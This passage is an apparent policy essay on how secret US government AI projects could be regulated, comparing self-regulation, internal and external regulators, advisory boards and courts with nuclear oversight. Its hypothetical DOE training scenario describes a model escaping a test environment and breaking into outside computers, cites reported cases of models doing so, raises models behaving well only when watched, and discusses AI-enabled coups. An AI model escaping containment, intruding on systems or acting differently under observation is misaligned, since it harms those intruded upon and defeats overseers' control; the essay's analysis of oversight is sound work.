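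Horowitz sees more continuity than change between Biden's and Trump's policies, and he seems to be right about who regulates. Biden's framework was stricter in some ways, but it also relied on agencies to police themselves. Testing changed more. Under Biden, companies could voluntarily submit their most capable models to a civilian standards body, while Trump's memo has national security agencies build their own capacity to test. This gives the government more expertise, but places it inside the agencies that operate the systems.

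### Whether the White House accord covers government projects

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of oversight each company should have: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

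In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones, so a government laboratory that trained its own model would fall outside it. If an agency ran one of the six companies' models on a secret network, the auditor could check the company's controls but would have no right to see what the agency did with the model. The companies have thus promised more outside auditing than the government requires of its own agencies.

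The official in charge also has a conflict of interest. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House task force that agreed on the deadlines with the companies. He has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Under the June memo, he is also responsible for getting advanced models to intelligence agencies quickly.

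The public has had little chance to judge the government's standards. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government may have good reasons to keep particular tests secret, since a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could teach people something about making them. It seems to have less reason to hide who conducts the tests and what happens when a model fails.

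### The case for undivided control

The main argument for keeping outside regulators away from military AI is that they would slow its adoption. The White House says that earlier administrations slowed the armed forces with "undue bureaucracy" while rivals adopted AI with little regard for human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memo as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing adoption. If a rival's AI could find weaknesses in American networks, a regulator's delay might itself put people in danger.

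Rickover's argument, the second, is that shared control leaves nobody clearly responsible. Horowitz says experts from both parties have long wanted a human chain of command to answer for military AI. He adds that this works only if the people in charge respect checks from other institutions, and he doubts that many people trust the current White House to do so.

Supporters of undivided control want to avoid disputes like the one between the Department of Defense and Anthropic. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. In the June memo, the president told agencies to ensure that no company could disable or materially change a system they depended on without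 the government's knowledge and approval.

The government has a fair point that soldiers should not discover in the middle of a battle that a supplier has switched off their software, and no one elected Anthropic to decide what the armed forces may do. But a supplier that can refuse is an outside check, if an odd one, and a government that trained its own models would not have even that. Nguyen thinks the dispute left open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. He wants Congress to decide, to put the memo's accountability rules and its ban on unlawful surveillance into law, and to fund independent evaluation of AI systems.

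The need for speed is a good reason to let a commander use an approved system without asking permission each time, but a weaker reason to exempt a training run, which takes months to plan and does not happen under fire.

### A secret laboratory prepares to train a model

Suppose a classified DOE laboratory is about to spend 90 days training a model more capable than any company's. The intelligence agencies want it by a fixed date. During tests, a smaller version reached the internet and broke into another organisation's computers. This is a realistic worry, since Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into outside systems without authorisation.

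In its safety case, the laboratory argues that the new model will be safe because it will run on computers with no internet connection and staff will monitor it. A careful reader would ask whether the earlier test environment was also supposed to be sealed, and whether staff would notice if the model behaved well only when watched.

No American law now requires such a safety case from a federal laboratory. The table assumes that Congress or the department has introduced one, and shows how the five answers would then work:

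| Arrangement | See the safety case | Stop the run | Punish a breach | Tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The laboratory and DOE | The laboratory's director or the energy secretary | DOE, through jobs and contracts | DOE |
| Internal regulator | Its own cleared staff | The regulator, unless the secretary overrules it | DOE, on the regulator's advice | The regulator, if DOE agrees |
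| External regulator | Cleared inspectors | The regulator, by refusing permission | The regulator, if Congress allows fines | The regulator, without the secret details |
| Advisory board | Its cleared staff, if DOE cooperates | Only the secretary or president | Only DOE | The board, in unclassified recommendations |
| Courts | A judge, in private | A judge, if somebody sues in time | A court, where Congress has waived immunity | The court, in its judgment |

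Self-regulation is closest to the present system. It could work if the laboratory's director had the expertise and protection that the director of Naval Reactors has. An ordinary director who stopped a training run would disappoint the people who control the laboratory's budget.

An internal regulator could read everything and would probably ask about the earlier escape. If it ordered a delay, the laboratory would appeal to the energy secretary, who had promised the model to the intelligence agencies. The secretary might well support the regulator, but the public would be unlikely to find out either way.

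An external regulator could refuse to let the run start until the laboratory had explained how the smaller model got out. Congress would have to create this regulator or give legal powers to an existing body. The regulator might still not be fully independent of the president, who since 2025 has claimed the power to decide how regulators interpret the law. A president who wanted the model could press the regulator to give way, though this would take more effort than privately instructing a laboratory director and would be more likely to leave a record.

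An advisory board modelled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) would be too slow to do much about a 90-day training run. On the DNFSB's timetable, if the board sent a draft recommendation on the day training began, the secretary's answer could arrive on day 75, with 15 days left. Extending the secretary's deadline could push the answer past the end of the run. The board could send the president an urgent warning, but the president would decide whether to act on it.

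The courts would have trouble acting before the training run because the people who might sue wouldn't know about it. If a worker revealed the plan, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, as it did in lawsuits over the burning of waste at Groom Lake. After an accident, victims could sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, as residents did over the fuel leak at Red Hill. But that law exempts officials' policy judgments, and the government would probably argue that the decision to train the model was one. Prosecutors might charge a contractor that had lied to inspectors, but only after the harm had happened.

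### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear regulator can license a site because the reactor stays there. The trained part of an AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model on other suitable computers. If a regulator closed the laboratory after a theft, the stolen copy would still work. Authorised copies are a problem too, because under the June memo, agencies are to share their AI across the national security services where possible and set up exchanges for models. Inspectors would have to follow a model from agency to agency, because one they had approved for translating documents could end up helping to choose targets.

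AI is easier to regulate in one respect, because a regulator's threat to stop the work would be more believable. A sudden shutdown can be dangerous on a submarine or at a plutonium plant, but engineers can usually pause a training run, save their progress and continue later. The pause costs money and may forfeit an advantage over a rival, but it doesn't put anyone in danger.

Nuclear safety regulators also mainly worry about accidents. A reactor is safe if it does exactly what its operators want, but an AI system that does so could help them spy on opponents or rig an election. The White House memo calls for AI to be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. Tests of steerability would not show whether those objectives were legal. An internal regulator is particularly poorly placed to deal with misuse, because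 it might have to report it to the person responsible.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines an extreme version of this danger. People who seize power normally need many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group in control of it would need far fewer allies. The paper proposes rules against using AI for this purpose, audits for hidden loyalties in models, and shared access to the most advanced systems so that no small group controls them alone. These proposals go beyond ordinary safety regulation and would probably require legislators or judges to have some access to a secret project, since every official inside the executive branch ultimately answers to the same president.

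Skilled inspectors would also be hard to find. The memo provides for special hiring and pay powers and a reserve of outside AI experts, which suggests that the government lacks enough skilled people even to run its own systems. A regulator would compete with the agencies and the companies for the same people. Borrowing staff from companies would help, but they might later have to judge a former employer's model.

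Nuclear inspectors could also rely on better theory than AI inspectors have. Engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave if it loses its cooling water, but there is no equation for how likely a new AI model is to deceive its testers. Experts could therefore reasonably disagree about the same AI safety case.

Some of the most useful questions need much less expertise, as was true at Windscale. An inspector at the AI laboratory could ask who can copy the weights, whether anyone reads the monitoring logs at night, and who has the authority to halt the run without first calling Washington.
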